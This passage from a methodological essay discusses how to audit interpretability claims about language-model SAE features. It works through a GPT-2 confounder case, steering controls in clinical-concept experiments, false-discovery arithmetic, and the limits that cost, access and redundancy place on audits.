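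8. Report nulls. The report should list every feature tested, including those that failed, and the smallest effect each test could have detected. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* page requires each partial verdict to name the kinds of evidence that are still missing, so that nobody can upgrade the claim by quoting it selectively.

### Feature 17,491

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, show what some of these steps can catch. They gave GPT-2 Small 300 sentences of the "Mary and John" type, in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. It got 239 right and 61 wrong. They then compared 24,576 SAE features at layer 8 between the failures and the successes.

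Feature 17,491 had the largest difference, at 2.93 standard deviations, with an average strength of 10.3 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label referred to cryptographic keys and scored 96 out of 100. The difference arose because the object was "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and the model failed on 42 of them, compared with 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi initially thought the cryptography feature was interfering with the task.

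If the feature were causing the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts. Instead, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. The paper's abstract concludes that the feature is not "a sufficient cause", but the experiment tests whether the failures depend on the feature, not whether it is enough to cause them.

They then generated five sets of prompts from different random seeds, including the original set. The model failed on 75–93% of the "keys" prompts in every set, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one. This overstates the instability, because the features that replaced it ranked second, third and fifth in the original list, with almost equal scores, and small changes in the prompts could easily reorder them. Every set used the same dictionary, so the experiment doesn't show whether a retrained SAE would contain the feature.

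The near-ties suggest that a better test would be to remove the top ten features together and see whether they compensate for one another. All ten were almost inactive on successful prompts, so they may all respond to "keys". Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not try this test, and they acknowledge that several features, or an earlier layer, could still be responsible. Their result rules out the simplest explanation, that this one feature causes the failures at this layer.

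Splitting the prompts by object exposed "keys" as a confounder. Without the "keys" prompts, the number of features significantly linked to failure fell from 146 to 5. Shuffling the labels would not have caught the mistake, because that control only tests whether a link could be due to chance. The link between "keys" and failure was real, so the feature's true score would have been far above its shuffled scores.

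The behaviour measure counts any first word other than the right name as a failure. After "gave the keys to", the model might continue with "the", as in "the house", without confusing the two people. Reading the 42 failed answers would have been an easy way to check for this before looking for a mechanism.

### Controls for clinical concepts

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used more controls but tested only steering. Their data were 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, grouped by main diagnosis into 17 broad disease categories. For each category, they compared SAE features on notes inside and outside it and turned the differences into a single direction. They then added the direction at the last token while a model chose the category from a list, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They chose the layer and strength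 on half of the notes and tested on the other half.

Each of their four controls replaces one part of the experiment:

- Shuffled category labels test whether the search would produce a useful direction without any real diagnosis behind it.
- The direction for a different disease tests whether any push towards medicine helps.
- Random directions of equal size measure the effect of disturbing the model.
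- The unembedding direction for the right answer's letter tests for a shortcut that merely promotes that letter.

The table shows results for five of the 11 models, in percentage points. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the last column as the effect of the concept itself.

| Model | Matching direction | Random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +4.1 | −1.7 | +5.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, pretrained | +0.6 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
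| Gemma-3-27B, pretrained | +0.2 | −3.2 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

In the two pretrained Gemma models, most of the difference comes from the damage that random directions do, so a direction with no effect would still have scored 3.5 points in one model and 3.2 in the other. The direction for a different disease is a fairer comparison, because it comes from real activations and is less likely to disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. An auditor should report the raw effect alongside any difference from a control.

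Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked whether their edits changed the models' answers. In one model, an edit strength that worked well elsewhere changed only 13 of 1,624 written answers, and a random direction changed 12. When they rescaled the edit to suit that model's activations, it changed 118. Without these counts, the weak edit would have looked like evidence that the concept has no effect. They also trained a second dictionary on one of the models, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with the originals.

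The experiments support control in most of the models, but none of the tests removes a concept's natural signal, so the paper's claim that the models causally use these concepts needs further work. The answer list also has the wrong codes for eleven categories. For example, it gives circulatory diseases the codes 460–519, which belong to respiratory diseases in the ICD-9 classification. For a patient with pneumonia, the category name and the code range therefore point to different answers.

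### How many findings to believe

Testing shortlisted features changes how much an auditor should trust the ones that pass. Suppose an auditor shortlists 50 features and the model uses 13% of them, about the share Blackwell and Holman found (2 in 15). The test detects 80% of used features (its power) and wrongly passes 5% of unused ones.

The model uses 50 × 0.13 = 6.5 of the features, and 6.5 × 0.8 = 5.2 of those pass. Of the 43.5 idle features, 43.5 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2 pass. The share of passes that are right is therefore

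5.2 / (5.2 + 2.2) ≈ 0.70

An auditor who names a feature from the shortlist without running the test has a 13% chance of naming one the model uses. If the auditor names only features that pass the test, the chance rises to about 70%, which leaves a false discovery rate of about 30%. About 43 features fail the test, and on average the model uses 1.3 of them.

The result depends heavily on the share of shortlisted features that the model uses, and 2 in 15 is a poor estimate of that share. If the model used only 2% of the shortlist, about 0.8 used features and 2.5 unused ones would pass, so about three-quarters of the findings would be false.

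A second test on new prompts helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the original 13%, about 4.2 used features and 0.1 idle ones would pass both tests, so 97% of the findings would be right. But the two tests' errors often share a cause. If removing an idle feature disturbs the output because its direction overlaps with a used feature's, the mistake will probably recur on new prompts. The second test should therefore change the control or the dictionary as well as the prompts.

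### Cost, access and redundancy

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes evaluating interpretability methods on five dimensions, but acknowledges that doing so could require prohibitive resources in large studies and that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's main run, by contrast, took only about 20 minutes on a laptop, and their ablation, comparison with raw activations and five-seed run each took under 10. However, they tested a tiny model, GPT-2 Small, and its answers were only one word long.

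The work needed to certify a claim also depends on how close the result lies to the chosen threshold. *The price of knowing how a network computes* finds that this work grows with the inverse square of the gap. The share of claims left unresolved shrinks only with the inverse square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget halves that share. An auditor can reduce the work by marking borderline features as unresolved and by testing for use only where the answer would change a decision, such as whether to suppress a feature.

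Most of these tests require access to weights or activations, which outside auditors often lack. An auditor who can only chat with a model can confirm a behaviour but can't establish which feature produces it. As a partial solution, the auditor can choose the features, controls and prompts, and the developer can run the tests and return every result, though the auditor then has to trust the developer's code and logs. For a model fine-tuned with LoRA, access should include the original model, because the auditor needs it to tell a signal that fine-tuning added from one that was already there.

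Redundancy is the most serious technical objection. If an audit accepts only features whose individual removal changes the behaviour, it will reject real mechanisms that have backups or whose removal is offset by later layers. Suppose redundancy cuts the power of the test in the worked example from 80% to 40%. Then only 2.6 of the 6.5 features that the model uses pass, along with the same 2.2 unused ones, and the share of correct findings falls to 54%.

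Group ablation and rescue detect some used features that a single ablation misses. They also give an unused feature more chances to pass by luck, so the auditor has to count them as extra tests. The auditor should report a feature that fails a single ablation as "use not shown". Reporting it as "not used" also requires null results from group ablation and rescue, and a successful positive control.

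Auditors can't test every feature in a large model, let alone every group of features, but they can test a random sample. If 60 randomly chosen features all have no effect, an auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the dictionary's features have any effect, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. But 5% of a million-feature dictionary is 50,000 features, and a hidden behaviour may need only a few. Sampling can therefore estimate what share of features the model uses, but it can't rule out a hidden behaviour. So auditors should usually test specific suspicions and state which parts of the model and which kinds of prompt they did not examine.
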